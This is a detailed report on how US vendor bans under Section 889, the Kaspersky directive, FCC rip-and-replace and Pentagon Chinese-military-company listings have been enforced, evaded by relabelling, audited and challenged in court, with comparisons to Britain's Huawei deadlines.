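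The department's methods later came up in one of the few bid protests about Section 889. The protest, decided by GAO, which rules on bid protests as well as auditing agencies, concerned an order for personal computers placed through a government-wide technology contract. Washington Technology's *Are agencies doing enough to enforce Section 889?* reported that AATD had won part of the work with Lenovo machines. Two other companies, Sierra7 and V3Gate, argued that the machines broke the ban and that the department should have investigated.

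The department had told bidders that it would accept their own certifications of compliance, and GAO ruled that it could. Lucas Hanback, a government contracts lawyer, concluded that a protester must now find something in the winning proposal that contradicts the certification. That is hard, because a company that breaks the rule has no reason to mention it in its bid.

The protesters did not have a strong case on the facts. Lenovo is not one of the five companies named in Section 889, and the protesters relied on a 2019 Pentagon inspector general's report and 2015 cybersecurity alerts that warned of risks with Lenovo products. GAO also found "no evidence that the contracting officer was aware of these sources". An official who had seen proof that a product contained Dahua parts might find it harder to ignore. Even so, the ruling weakens a potentially useful check, since rival bidders know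 the market and have a strong motive to expose a false claim.

The current purchasing rules require little more of officials. *FAR Overhaul* directs contracting officers to work with the office that needs the product to review proposals for banned items "if needed". It also sets out penalties for companies that falsely certify they have no prohibited business in Sudan or Iran, including exclusion from federal contracts for up to three years for Sudan and at least two for Iran. It sets out no equivalent penalties for Section 889, so an agency that catches a false statement about Huawei equipment has to rely on its general powers.

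The False Claims Act gives the certifications more force. It lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment, and it lets insiders sue on the government's behalf for a share of the money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, so a contractor that refuses to check its own purchase records cannot use the modest standard of a reasonable inquiry as a defense. The JD Supra article advised companies to keep records of their inquiry in case a whistleblower challenged it.

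A contractor that searched its files and missed a relabelled camera has probably made an honest mistake rather than lied. Losses may also be hard to prove under Part B. If a company with a Huawei router sold the agency good office furniture, it is not obvious what the router cost the government.

### Aventura Technologies

A search of records misses white-labelled products because the records are wrong. From 2006 until 2019, Aventura Technologies, a security equipment company in Commack, New York, bought surveillance equipment from Chinese manufacturers and sold it as its own American-made product. Its goods included networked security cameras, night-vision cameras, body cameras and security turnstiles.

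About a quarter of Aventura's business was with the federal government. The Department of Justice put the company's sales at more than $88 million between November 2010 and the charges in November 2019, and the South China Morning Post reported that at least $20.7 million of its equipment went to federal customers. Officials later put total sales at more than $112 million, according to The Washington Times (2024), but that figure may include earlier years.

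The Army, Navy, Air Force, Department of Energy and Treasury all had Aventura's equipment. Prosecutors said some of it ended up on military bases and aircraft carriers, according to Newsday's *Aventura Technologies, of Commack, pleads guilty to selling Chinese goods*. The cameras had known flaws, and TIGTA, the inspector general for federal tax administration, said a hacker could use some of the flaws to control a camera remotely and obtain sensitive data.

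Jack Cabasso, who ran the company, worked to hide where the products came from. Some arrived from China already marked "Made in USA", with an American flag and Aventura's logo. He circulated a photograph of what he said was Aventura's assembly line, but prosecutors said it showed workers in a Chinese factory. In 2018, according to HeraldNet's *Charges*, he told an employee of a Chinese manufacturer that "the biggest problem" was that customers might notice the maker's initials on the circuit boards, and asked for the initials to be concealed. He also wrote to federal purchasing officials with accusations against his competitors.

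The scheme began to be exposed after Aventura sold 25 body cameras to the Air Force and security analysts discovered downloaded images. SecurityInformed reported that investigators then intercepted shipments from China to Commack and secretly marked them. The sales had gone on for 13 years by the time prosecutors charged the company and seven current and former employees.

All the individual defendants had pleaded guilty by March 2024, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Cabasso admitted telling customers that the equipment came from American factories. Aventura itself pleaded guilty on 19 March 2024 to two counts of mail and wire fraud conspiracy and one of illegal importation. Gibson Dunn's *Aventura Plea Hearing Transcript* (2025) shows that one of the fraud counts was for falsely presenting Cabasso's wife, Frances, as the company's head to win contracts reserved for businesses owned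 by women.

Aventura agreed to dissolve and to forfeit more than $3 million in seized assets. According to Courthouse News, these included its headquarters, a 70-foot yacht and more than 7,000 items of merchandise. The forfeited sum is roughly 3% of the $112 million in sales, although sales are not profit and the individual defendants also faced prison.

The charges rested on fraud and import law, so prosecutors did not need Section 889. Most of the sales came before Part A took effect in August 2019. The case is still relevant to the ban because Treasury officials told GAO that it was how they learned of covered cameras in their own buildings. According to GAO, the seller colluded with one of the companies that Section 889 covers.

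Certification would have done little to stop Aventura, which was already lying about its products for money. It also would not have helped an honest contractor that bought the cameras. With an invoice from a New York company and a box with an American flag on it, that contractor could have made a reasonable inquiry and certified in good faith that it used no covered equipment, because finding the truth required examining a device.

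A company can lawfully put its own name on a camera that Dahua made, a practice called white-labelling, as long as it does not lie about the camera's origin. The camera is still covered equipment, though, so the company cannot sell it to an agency. The Pentagon counted its networked surveillance devices in 2019 and found more than 300 from the five named companies. The count rose to about 1,500 when it added known affiliates and sellers that had disclosed that some of their products were covered. A contractor that searches its records only for the five names could therefore miss most of the covered equipment it has.

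The June 2026 proposal would widen the definition of who "produced" a piece of equipment to include a company that designed it, developed it or licensed the intellectual property in it. Equipment made to a Hikvision design would then be covered even if the factory had no link to Hikvision. This would close one way around the ban, but contractors would also have to establish where the design and intellectual property came from, which isn't on the label or the invoice.

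### Checking for FASCSA orders

Section 889 gives contractors a starting list of five companies. FASCSA orders can name any supplier at any time, so contractors have to keep checking for them. Before bidding, a company must search SAM, the government's contractor database, for the phrase "FASCSA order" and check whether the invitation to bid lists any orders that the database does not show. It then certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that it will not supply or use anything that an applicable order prohibits. After winning the contract, it must search the database again at least every three months.

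The first published order, against Acronis, barred intelligence agencies from buying the company's products. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the agencies also had to remove them from their information systems, including those that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. The database entry, reproduced in Crowell & Moring's *Off the (Supply) Chain* (2025), also covers affiliates "doing business under various names", so contractors needed to search their records for more than the name "Acronis".

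Contractors may not supply Acronis products to the agencies concerned or use them to perform new or modified contracts for those agencies. This restriction is much narrower than Part B. A contractor could still back up its payroll records with Acronis, as long as it did not use the software for the agency's work.

The duty to check for past supply or use is wider than the ban. According to Inside Government Contracts, companies whose existing contracts with those agencies contained the FASCSA clause had to check whether they had already supplied or used Acronis products in that work, and report it if they had. A new order does not bind an existing contract until officials modify it. They should do so within six months of deciding that the contract needs the change, but if they miss the deadline they only have to record why. A product that the government considers too risky to buy can therefore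 remain in use for months without breaching the contract.

Which orders apply also depends on who is buying. By default, an order from the intelligence director does not apply to civilian or Pentagon contracts. But when many agencies share a contract, the agency that manages it must apply every kind of FASCSA order to it. The Acronis order was addressed to the intelligence agencies, but it also affected civilian agencies. Within days, GSA had removed the company's products from GSA Advantage, its online catalogue for federal buyers, as Mayer Brown reported.

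Subcontractors must obey the orders that apply to their contract, but the newer text exempts them from the quarterly check. They have to investigate and report only after they learn of a new order, which may not happen until the main contractor tells them.

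## Finding and removing banned products

Section 889 lets agencies keep the covered equipment they already own, so an agency can obey the law without knowing how much it has. Two members of the House asked for an audit of what was still in use. Between June 2024 and May 2026, GAO examined the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice, State and the Treasury. It chose them because each has an office in the intelligence community.

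GAO relied on the departments' own searches rather than searching any networks itself. It asked the departments what their searches had found since 2019 and then, in September 2025, asked each for a new department-wide search. Each department ran one on a single day between September and December, and GAO reviewed screenshots of the settings and the detailed results.

### What the six departments found

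Homeland Security, Justice, State and Treasury reported no covered equipment on their networks, either in the new searches or in the earlier ones. Energy found one possible device in a program office, but its officials suspected the scan had misidentified it and were still checking. The Pentagon found three devices in December 2025 and said it had blocked them from outside access while it worked to remove them.

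These totals leave out some banned products. Homeland Security also found and deleted software made by the named companies, but the audit covered hardware. Treasury had old analogue cameras in one building that were not connected to its network, and it was buying replacements. The Justice Department buys phones under waivers for work abroad, and these are not connected to the network either.

Even so, one possible and three confirmed devices are very few for six large departments. If these counts are accurate, Section 889 has almost cleared the departments' networks of banned products without requiring anyone to remove them. An earlier Pentagon count is a reason for caution.

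### The Pentagon's 2019 inventory

In 2019 the Pentagon's intelligence and security office asked the armed services, defence agencies and other parts of the department to count their cameras and video recorders covered by the ban and to record each device's model and location. Staff at many sites did this by walking around and looking at the devices.

Only 17 of the 46 components took part, but nearly all the others relied on a participating component for security or were tenants in its buildings. The office estimated that the 17 were responsible for more than 75% of the spaces likely to contain such equipment, so the inventory could still have missed almost a quarter of those spaces.

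The department's components found roughly 1,500 covered devices on its network, only about a fifth of which came from the five named companies. The rest came from known affiliates and from sellers that had disclosed covered products. The components also found more than 1,000 devices from the named companies on separate networks.

The office rated networked cameras in secure spaces as a high risk and stand-alone cameras in public spaces as a moderate risk. More than 40% of the roughly 300 networked devices from the named companies were in secure spaces, which include areas with classified information and critical operational facilities.

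From March to May 2021, the office and the department's chief information officers discussed what to do but could not agree, and the department took no further action at the time. It had known for up to two years that it had well over 100 high-risk cameras, with their models and locations on file. But Section 889 did not require it to remove them, and no official imposed a decision.

As of August 2025, officials did not know whether the stand-alone devices were still in use. One official thought most were probably gone, because the department usually replaces cameras when their warranties expire. If so, the department replaced them as a matter of routine, not because anyone ordered their removal.

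The Pentagon has since introduced a system called Comply-to-Connect. Components must identify every device on the network and check that it meets the department's security standards, such as having the required firewall and anti-malware software. They had until 30 September 2026 to get the system fully working. It should find old networked cameras, but not cameras that aren't connected to the network.

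Other parts of government had such cameras too. Forescout, a company that tracks devices on networks, counted 1,162 Hikvision and 822 Dahua devices on government networks in July 2019, a month before Part A took effect (Brewster, 2019, *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban*). A Forescout executive said that customers were still trying to locate the devices.

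### Search methods and their blind spots

All six departments searched the hardware inventories that federal security standards require them to keep. A search for "Hikvision" takes little time and can also find a device that is switched off. However, a Dahua camera sold under another brand may be listed under that brand, and a router that nobody recorded will not appear. The inventories also do not usually show who made the parts inside a device.

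All six departments also scanned their networks with software that detects active devices. Such software typically works out a device's maker from identifying numbers and how the device responds. It can find a router missing from the inventory, but only if the router is switched on and within reach of the scan. Most departments told GAO that their scans covered between 76% and 100% of their network equipment. The rest was mainly equipment on classified networks, where a compromised device could do great harm, and devices such as mobile phones that connect only occasionally.

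The Pentagon's December 2025 scan checked only the perimeter of its network. The command that ran it can also review scans that components run on their own parts of the network. It used those scans to find covered equipment, including routers, on Army and Navy networks, and then issued directives to both services.

Homeland Security, Justice and Treasury also searched their purchasing records, which can show equipment that was never connected to a network but may not show where it is now. Older records can also be misleading. State Department officials said that before Section 889, resellers did not have to disclose whether their products or components came from the named companies.

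Only the Pentagon documented a physical search, the 2019 inventory. Inspecting buildings is slow and expensive, but it can find a stand-alone camera that isn't in any record. Inspectors who rely on labels can still miss relabelled cameras like those Aventura sold.

A department is less likely to overlook a device if it uses several search methods together, but this helps much less when the device is labelled with the wrong name. A department can miss a relabelled camera in its inventory, its purchasing records and the building itself because the wrong name appears in all three.

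Five of the six departments also said they use tools that detect covered devices as they try to connect. Treasury requires its bureaus to automatically isolate any unauthorized device and cut off its access. These measures protect better than a one-day search, which would miss an old router plugged in the next morning. But a tool that blocks devices by manufacturer needs a list of the manufacturers to block.

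### Why the recent scans cannot settle the matter

GAO asked the departments to search for equipment from the five companies named in Section 889. The law also bans equipment from those companies' subsidiaries and affiliates, but GAO left them out of the search because there is no authoritative public list of them. A department that reported finding nothing may therefore still have banned equipment on the part of its network that it scanned.

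GAO narrowed the search because departments without a common list would each have searched for a different set of companies, making the results hard to compare. Officials also warned that any list would soon be out of date, since companies change their names and buy and sell subsidiaries.

But the Pentagon had compiled its own list of affiliates by 2019, and it found far more equipment when it searched beyond the five named companies. Even an incomplete list would probably have improved the 2025 searches too. The table compares the Pentagon's two searches.

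| | 2019 inventory | December 2025 scan |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Cameras and video recorders | Telecommunications and video surveillance equipment |
| Makers | The five named companies, known affiliates, and sellers that had disclosed covered products | The five named companies |
| Method | Counts by each component, often by visual inspection | Automated network scan |
| Reach | 17 of 46 components; devices on and off the main network | The perimeter of the main network |
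| Networked devices found | More than 300 from the named companies; about 1,500 in all | Three |

The drop from more than 300 devices to three therefore doesn't measure how much equipment the department removed. Some of the drop is probably real, since many of the old cameras must have worn out by 2025. The audit is good evidence that equipment from the five named companies is now rare on the parts of their networks that departments scanned. It provides little evidence about affiliates' equipment, for which the Pentagon's 2019 inventory remains the best public count.

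### Removing Kaspersky software

The Kaspersky directive went further than Section 889 by ordering agencies to remove the Kaspersky products they already had. Elaine Duke, then acting Secretary of Homeland Security, signed it on 13 September 2017.

Within 30 days, each agency had to list the Kaspersky-branded products on its systems, count the computers affected and explain how it had searched. An agency that found nothing had to report that too. By day 60, each agency with Kaspersky products had to give DHS a removal plan covering costs, replacement products, its contracts with Kaspersky and any security functions it would lose. On day 90, agencies were to start removing the products and regularly reporting their progress. Manfra (2017) told a House committee in *Written Testimony* that DHS had invited Kaspersky to respond in the meantime and could still change its instructions before day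 90.

Jeanette Manfra, the DHS official in charge of cybersecurity, told the committee in November that 96 of 102 agencies had complied so far and that about 15% had found Kaspersky software, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017). Most of those agencies had not bought it directly but had usually received it in a larger package of security products, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky Software Found at 15% of Federal Agencies* (2017). An agency that searched only its purchasing records for the name "Kaspersky" could easily have missed it.

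About six small agencies missed the first deadline because they lacked the tools to scan their systems. By 28 November every agency had completed a scan and drawn up any removal plan it needed, according to Nextgov's *Government Has Completed Phase Two of Kaspersky Ban* (2017).

DHS later told Brewster that by 9 April 2018, less than seven months after the directive, all agencies had confirmed that they either had no Kaspersky software on their networks or had taken action to remove it. Agencies that had taken action may not have finished removing the software, but Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who had led the campaign for a ban in Congress, said that May that every agency had complied.

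Contractors were further behind. At the same hearing, Kirstjen Nielsen, then Secretary of Homeland Security, said that they were still searching and that many outside suppliers had not known they had Kaspersky on their systems or in their products (The Washington Times, 2018).

### Kaspersky code in other companies' products

Agencies could comply with the directive fairly quickly, partly because it left out the hardest cases. It did not apply to national security systems or to certain Pentagon and intelligence systems, and it exempted Kaspersky's threat intelligence and security training services. Most importantly, it did not cover Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, such as a firewall sold under its maker's own brand with Kaspersky's virus scanner built in.

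The December 2017 law, which did cover such code, took effect on 1 October 2018. That May, The Daily Beast reported that several parts of the government had found Kaspersky code in routers, firewalls and other hardware and could not work out how to remove it. One official called the job "messy" and expected it to take much more than a year. Congress had provided no money to replace the devices.

Officials did not have a reliable list of affected products either. Kaspersky's website had named dozens of technology partners, including the network equipment makers Juniper, D-Link and Allied Telesis, but by then the company was sending American visitors to a version of the page without the list. Two congressional sources were unsure whether DHS kept any data on third-party products that contained Kaspersky's code.

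A company's name on the partner list did not prove that its devices were running Kaspersky code. Juniper said that its current products no longer included the software and that customers had to activate it themselves in older ones. An agency might therefore have owned an affected model without ever using the code, and it would have had to check how each device was set up to find out.

In August 2019, Brewster published research by Expanse, which had monitored traffic between the networks it studied and Kaspersky's servers. Expanse detected Kaspersky software on two military networks, eight other government networks and 14 defence contractors' networks. Its co-founder thought that some employees might have brought in their own copies, but that most of the software was embedded in other products. DHS maintained that agencies had removed Kaspersky from third-party technology as well.

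A later measurement supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Using data from their employer, the security ratings company Bitsight, Umbelino and Olcott found in *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban* that 19 US government agencies were still contacting Kaspersky's update servers on 30 November 2024, more than seven years after the directive. That number may include state and local agencies, which the federal bans on government use do not cover. The authors also acknowledge that some of the traffic could come from people researching Kaspersky rather than using its software.

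The Commerce Department's 2024 ban stopped Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States and from updating copies already in use. Two months after the ban took full effect, more than 40% of the American organizations that Bitsight had earlier seen using the products still appeared to have them. Use fell by 58% in the United States from April to November 2024, but by 69% in Germany, where the government had only warned against the software. The American ban may have influenced German customers too, so the difference doesn't show that warnings work better than bans. Stopping sales and updates did not remove the software from every computer, and a copy that nobody has deleted may keep trying to contact its update server.

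### Paying small carriers to replace Huawei and ZTE

Replacing a telephone network costs far more than deleting software. Congress set up a reimbursement programme, widely known as "rip and replace", to help American carriers remove, replace and dispose of Huawei and ZTE equipment. The FCC runs it, mainly for carriers with two million customers or fewer.

For several years the programme had too little money. Congress provided $1.9 billion in December 2020, but the FCC later approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, according to its *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). In 2022 the carriers were awarded only 39.5% of their approved costs, according to the FCC. A carrier could use that to replace the equipment on some of its towers while still running Huawei equipment on the others.

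In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC borrowed the full amount in March 2025, raised the small carriers' awards to 100% of their approved estimates and began paying out the new money that May. Most carriers then had until 8 May 2026 to finish. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* reported in September 2026 that the FCC had repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies.

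Carriers had completed only 13 of the 126 projects by the FCC's December 2025 report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). By the next report, on 15 June 2026, they had completed 53, or 42%. Full funding appears to have made a large difference, although some carriers may have waited until the deadline to file their paperwork.

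Most of the others needed more time. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026) reported that the FCC gave 26 companies extensions a week before the deadline. The agency had turned down two requests in March because the carriers had not adequately explained why the delay was beyond their control.

Lack of money was no longer the main problem. About 35% of the carriers that filed the latest progress updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. About 15% reported labour shortages, 15% reported weather delays, and 11% were waiting for permits or site access.

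The FCC's September notice, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), describes four of the delays. Country Wireless had five towers left in northern Wisconsin, but the towers' owner allowed only certified crews to climb them, and the crew Country Wireless had booked withdrew. NfinityLink had to find a new supplier for its core network equipment and faced a wait of up to 12 months because data centre construction was using up the supply. It also lost six weeks to a ransomware attack. The FCC gave NfinityLink until March 2027, while most of the other unfinished carriers had until 8 November 2026.

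The 42% figure probably understates how much Huawei and ZTE equipment the carriers had removed, because the FCC counts a project as complete only when the replacement is finished too. Copper Valley Wireless, in Alaska, for example, had removed and disposed of all its covered equipment but was still connecting and testing two devices in its new network.

The figure also covers only carriers that joined the programme, and only the equipment in their networks when they applied. One larger company, Level 3, has received less than 30% of its approved costs and has until May 2027 to finish. Other networks may have received no help. *House probe finds gaps in U.S. effort to remove Chinese telecom risks* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) describes a congressional investigation into the dangers that remain in private networks.

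The FCC checks the work more closely than agencies check contractors under Section 889. Carriers must report their progress every 90 days, account for their spending twice a year and let inspectors in. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem must repay all the money. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing inspectors access to two sites. The government has this leverage because it is paying for the work, and it has much less over companies that must replace equipment at their own expense.

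### Britain's deadlines for Huawei

Britain gave its telephone companies more time and set different deadlines for different parts of their networks. In October 2022 the government sent legal notices to 35 operators, requiring them to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The government's *Final Huawei Designated Vendor Direction* also gave operators until 31 October 2023 to reduce Huawei's share of certain kinds of equipment to 35%, and until 31 December 2023 to stop using Huawei in the core of their networks, the central systems that manage calls and data.

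The UK government's original deadline for removing Huawei from the 5G core was January 2023. It extended the deadline by 11 months after BT, one of the largest operators, blamed Covid lockdowns for delays and warned that moving too fast could cause outages, according to Fierce Network's *UK extends deadline to remove Huawei 5G core gear*.

BT also narrowly missed the later date. In January 2024 it told Bloomberg that equipment from other makers was handling more than 99% of its core traffic, including all 4G and 5G calls and data. The rest was on its old 2G and 3G networks. BT had moved 30 million customers. It had earlier estimated that complying with the restrictions would cost £500 million.

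The public cannot easily find out how the other operators did. Ofcom, the communications regulator, sent the government a report on the core deadline in March 2024 but refused to release it, even in summary. It said the law prohibits it from disclosing information about individual businesses without their consent (*Freedom of Information request*, 2024). Two years later, someone asked for a list of breaches by the four main mobile companies. Ofcom replied that it had no such list, because it only collects the information and the minister decides who has complied (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). The final 5G deadline is still a year away.

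### When removal gets finished

Agencies came closest to removing Kaspersky-branded software completely. They could find it by name, delete it without rebuilding anything and buy another antivirus program. Only about 15% of agencies had it. They also had an order to remove it and had to keep reporting until they were done.

Embedded Kaspersky code was much harder to remove, even though Congress had also set a deadline for removing it. Officials did not know which devices contained the code and had no money to replace them.

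Agencies may leave banned equipment in place even when they know where it is. The Pentagon had a list of its cameras, graded by risk, but took no action on them in 2021 because the law did not require it to and its officials disagreed. An order with a deadline would have forced a decision, and a single official with the authority to decide might have done so too.

Funding matters most when the banned product is part of an expensive system. Small carriers knew where their Huawei equipment was and had a legal duty to replace it, but most could not finish until the government covered the full cost. Even then, they had to wait for parts and crews. BT, a much larger company, moved nearly all its core traffic at its own expense, about a year after the original deadline. Both cases suggest that a phase-out can still succeed after an extension if the operator has the means to finish and must keep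 showing progress.

These cases differ in too many ways to show how much each condition matters on its own. It is also hard to be sure a removal is complete when the equipment's owner is the one reporting it. Expanse found signs of Kaspersky on government networks 16 months after every agency had given DHS its confirmation. Some of that software was probably outside the original directive, but the agencies' own reports would not have revealed it.

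If an agency leaves banned hardware in place, most of it will eventually wear out, and a ban on buying more will keep the agency from replacing it with the same brand. This costs little and may be good enough for a camera in a public car park. It is a poor way to deal with a camera in a room where people handle classified information, because the camera could stay there for five years or more after the government decides that its maker is a threat.

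## Bans that were struck down, reversed or left unenforced

Removing banned equipment can take years, so a ban has to outlast lawsuits and policy changes to have its full effect. Congress's bans on Kaspersky and Huawei survived lawsuits from both companies. Bans that rest on an agency's decision have done worse in court. Presidents have also given up in negotiations, or declined to enforce, some measures that no court had ruled against.

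### Kaspersky and Huawei in court

Both companies relied mainly on the Constitution's clause against bills of attainder, which in Britain were acts of Parliament that sentenced named people to death without a trial. American courts read the clause more broadly, to cover any law that punishes a named person, for example by banishment or by confiscating property. A vendor ban looks vulnerable under this clause because it names its target and offers no hearing.

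The D.C. Circuit appeals court rejected Kaspersky's claim on 30 November 2018. In *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2018), Judge Tatel explained that a law is a bill of attainder only if it both singles someone out and punishes them. The government admitted that the December 2017 law singled out Kaspersky, so the outcome depended on whether losing the government as a customer is a punishment.

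Courts use three tests to decide whether a law punishes a company. In the most important, they compare the burden on the company with the law's stated purpose. The two don't have to match closely, but the company wins if the burden is so excessive that the purpose looks like a pretext. Courts also ask whether the burden resembles punishments that legislatures imposed in the past, and whether the record shows that Congress meant to punish.

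Kaspersky failed all three tests. Experts had warned Congress that Russia could gain access through the software. Only the government had stopped using it, and everyone else could still buy it. Kaspersky proposed milder options, such as an expiry date for the ban or debarment, the ordinary procedure for excluding a contractor. Judge Tatel answered that debarment stops only new contracts and would have left the installed software in place.

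The historical cases didn't help Kaspersky either, because they involved people, such as Confederate sympathizers shut out of their professions and suspected communists cut from the federal payroll. Tatel thought a company could not suffer disgrace in the same way, and compared the ban to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". As evidence of motive, Kaspersky could cite only a few public comments by Senator Shaheen, which the court read as concern about security.

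The court held that Congress could act on a threat before it caused provable harm. It did not decide whether Kaspersky was dangerous, and consulted the hearings only to learn what Congress had been told. This standard is very lenient toward legislatures, but the ban met it partly because it covered only the government's own use, which could be described as a customer's choice. A law that stopped everyone from buying the software would have been harder to describe that way.

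Kaspersky had also sued over the 2017 directive. The court dismissed that case because the law prohibited everything the directive did and more, so cancelling the directive would not have helped the company. As a result, no court ruled on whether the department's evidence justified its order.

Huawei sued over Section 889 on 6 March 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Huawei v. United States* (2019). It had stronger evidence of hostility than Kaspersky did. One senator had said that the "only fitting punishment" would be to give Huawei "the death penalty", meaning to put it out of business in the United States. Judge Mazzant (2020), in *Huawei Technologies USA, Inc. v. United States of America*, called such remarks concerning but ruled against the company on 18 February 2020. He reasoned that a few senators did not speak for Congress and that the law did not drive Huawei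 out of the country.

Mazzant contrasted Section 889 with a New York law that barred Consolidated Edison, a power company, from charging customers for the costs of an outage after the company kept running a generator it knew was defective. An appeals court struck down that law because it penalized the company for one past incident, whereas Section 889 mentions no incident. An early House version of Section 889 listed 15 findings, many about Huawei's and ZTE's conduct or ties to the Chinese state. The final text omitted them all, which made it harder for Huawei to argue that Congress had found it guilty.

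Huawei proposed security testing as a milder alternative. Mazzant rejected this, citing a 2012 House intelligence committee report's warning that testing could create a false sense of security. Huawei also argued that a law that lets agencies keep their old Huawei equipment cannot really be about security. Mazzant replied that a law doesn't have to do everything it could. He counted the law's limits, such as covering only "substantial or essential" components, as signs that Congress had tailored it to the risk, so the omissions that weaken Section 889 in practice made it easier to defend.

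Mazzant's answer to the complaint that the ban was permanent is less convincing. He pointed out that the Director of National Intelligence can grant waivers and that Congress passes a new defence act every year. But a waiver does not clear Huawei's name, and Section 889 stays in force unless Congress changes it. The ruling did not depend on this point.

Huawei's two other claims also failed. It argued that Congress had taken away its contracts without due process, and that Congress had done the work of judges and officials by passing judgment on a single company. Mazzant held that the law needed only a rational link to a legitimate purpose, and that Congress may pass laws about just one company.

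### What courts ask of an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review agency decisions, requires an agency to base a decision on evidence and show how the evidence leads to its conclusion. Judges defer to agencies on national security, but they still check this reasoning.

The Pentagon failed that check over Xiaomi, a Chinese smartphone maker. On 14 January 2021, six days before the end of President Trump's first term, it designated the company a "Communist Chinese military company". The designation barred Americans from investing in Xiaomi but did not stop agencies from buying its phones, so it was not a vendor ban. It is still a useful comparison because an agency, rather than Congress, chose the target.

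In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the Pentagon's designation of Xiaomi on 12 March 2021, three days before the resulting investment ban was due to start taking effect. The Pentagon had justified its decision in a two-page memo that misquoted the law. The two facts in the memo were that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its chief executive had received a state award as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". It stated that Xiaomi met the criteria for designation but did not explain why.

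Xiaomi's 5G and AI technology and a Chinese state award to its founder were weak evidence for the Pentagon's case against the company. Xiaomi's competitors were also selling phones with 5G and AI features, and the court worried that the Pentagon's logic could reach any Chinese company whose technology had a military use. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004, including the heads of an infant formula company and a chilli sauce brand.

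The court also rejected the Pentagon's argument that Xiaomi was "affiliated" with the Chinese military because the two had a common purpose or close association. It held that the statute's term requires effective control or common ownership, a meaning close to the one in the Pentagon's own regulations.

Xiaomi could also show that it needed urgent help, because its market value had fallen by about $10 billion in a month and a European customer had abandoned a planned partnership. The new administration did not continue to contest the case, and a court order cancelled the designation on 25 May 2021, according to Willkie's *OFAC publishes frequently asked question regarding Xiaomi Corporation* (2021).

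Congress gave no reasons in Section 889, and Judge Mazzant held that it did not have to. To overturn a statute, a company must therefore show that Congress had no real purpose other than punishment, but it can overturn an agency's designation by showing that the agency did its work badly.

The Pentagon keeps a newer list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2021. A listed company can't contract with the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security, so this list does work as a vendor ban. In August 2026 judges ruled at least partly against it three times in 12 days.

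In the first ruling, on 7 August, a trial judge temporarily barred the Pentagon from enforcing its listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese drug research and manufacturing company. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), he found factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons for the listing.

DJI did less well a week later. The Pentagon had relied on a news article reporting that China's economic planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said it had never received assistance through that status. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) accepted the Pentagon's inference that DJI had, because the threshold for evidence "is not high".

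An agency's designation is easier to defend when Congress requires the agency to prove less. The Pentagon had to show that Xiaomi was controlled by the Chinese military or shared an owner with it. The newer law used against DJI has a wider definition, so the Pentagon could rely on state assistance linked to military planning, though that evidence may look hardly better than the "socialist builder" award cited in the Xiaomi case. Congress widened the definition again in December 2024.

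The appeals court sided with DJI on one point. The Pentagon also had to show that DJI contributes to China's defence industry, but it had blacked out its entire explanation. The court held that the trial judge was wrong to find support for this requirement in the unclassified record, and sent the case back. McNabb (2026) reported in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* that DJI stayed on the list.

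Four days later the same court ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), the court held that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai its unclassified evidence and let it reply before making the listing final. The Pentagon argued that advance warning would help companies hide their ties to foreign governments. The court found this too general, especially since Hesai was already on the list and knew the Pentagon was interested in it. The court did not rule out postponing notice when an agency can explain specifically why a warning would do harm.

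DJI had also complained about the lack of notice, and lost. It argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its trade, which was hard to maintain for the world's leading drone seller. Hesai argued that the listing automatically barred it from some federal contracts. DJI was also barred from them but did not base its appeal on that, so the results differed more because of the lawyers' choices than because of the strength of the evidence.

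A win of this kind may not last, because the agency can repair its decision and list the company again. The Pentagon had already withdrawn and reissued Hesai's listing once, in October 2024, during the first lawsuit. In June 2026, before either appeal was decided, it issued a new list that again included Hesai and DJI, this time with published reasons. A company can therefore spend two years in court and then face a better-prepared case. The same requirements for reasons and procedure apply when agencies act against American companies, as the rulings on Anthropic's designation in 2026 illustrate.

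### ZTE and Huawei's suppliers

The US government has reversed or softened several measures without losing in court. Two were export bans that stopped American companies from selling to ZTE and Huawei. These restricted sales to a vendor rather than purchases from it, but they show how firmly an administration sticks to a measure against a named company when the measure's downsides grow.

ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally shipping American goods to Iran. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees involved, and barred American companies from supplying it for seven years. ZTE, which depended on American chips, halted its main operations within weeks. President Trump then announced that he was working with China's president to get the company back into business.

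Under a settlement with the US Commerce Department announced on 7 June 2018, ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow, which it would lose if it broke the rules again. It also had to replace its board and senior managers and, for ten years, accept compliance monitors chosen by the department. The department lifted the export ban on 13 July, about three months after imposing it.

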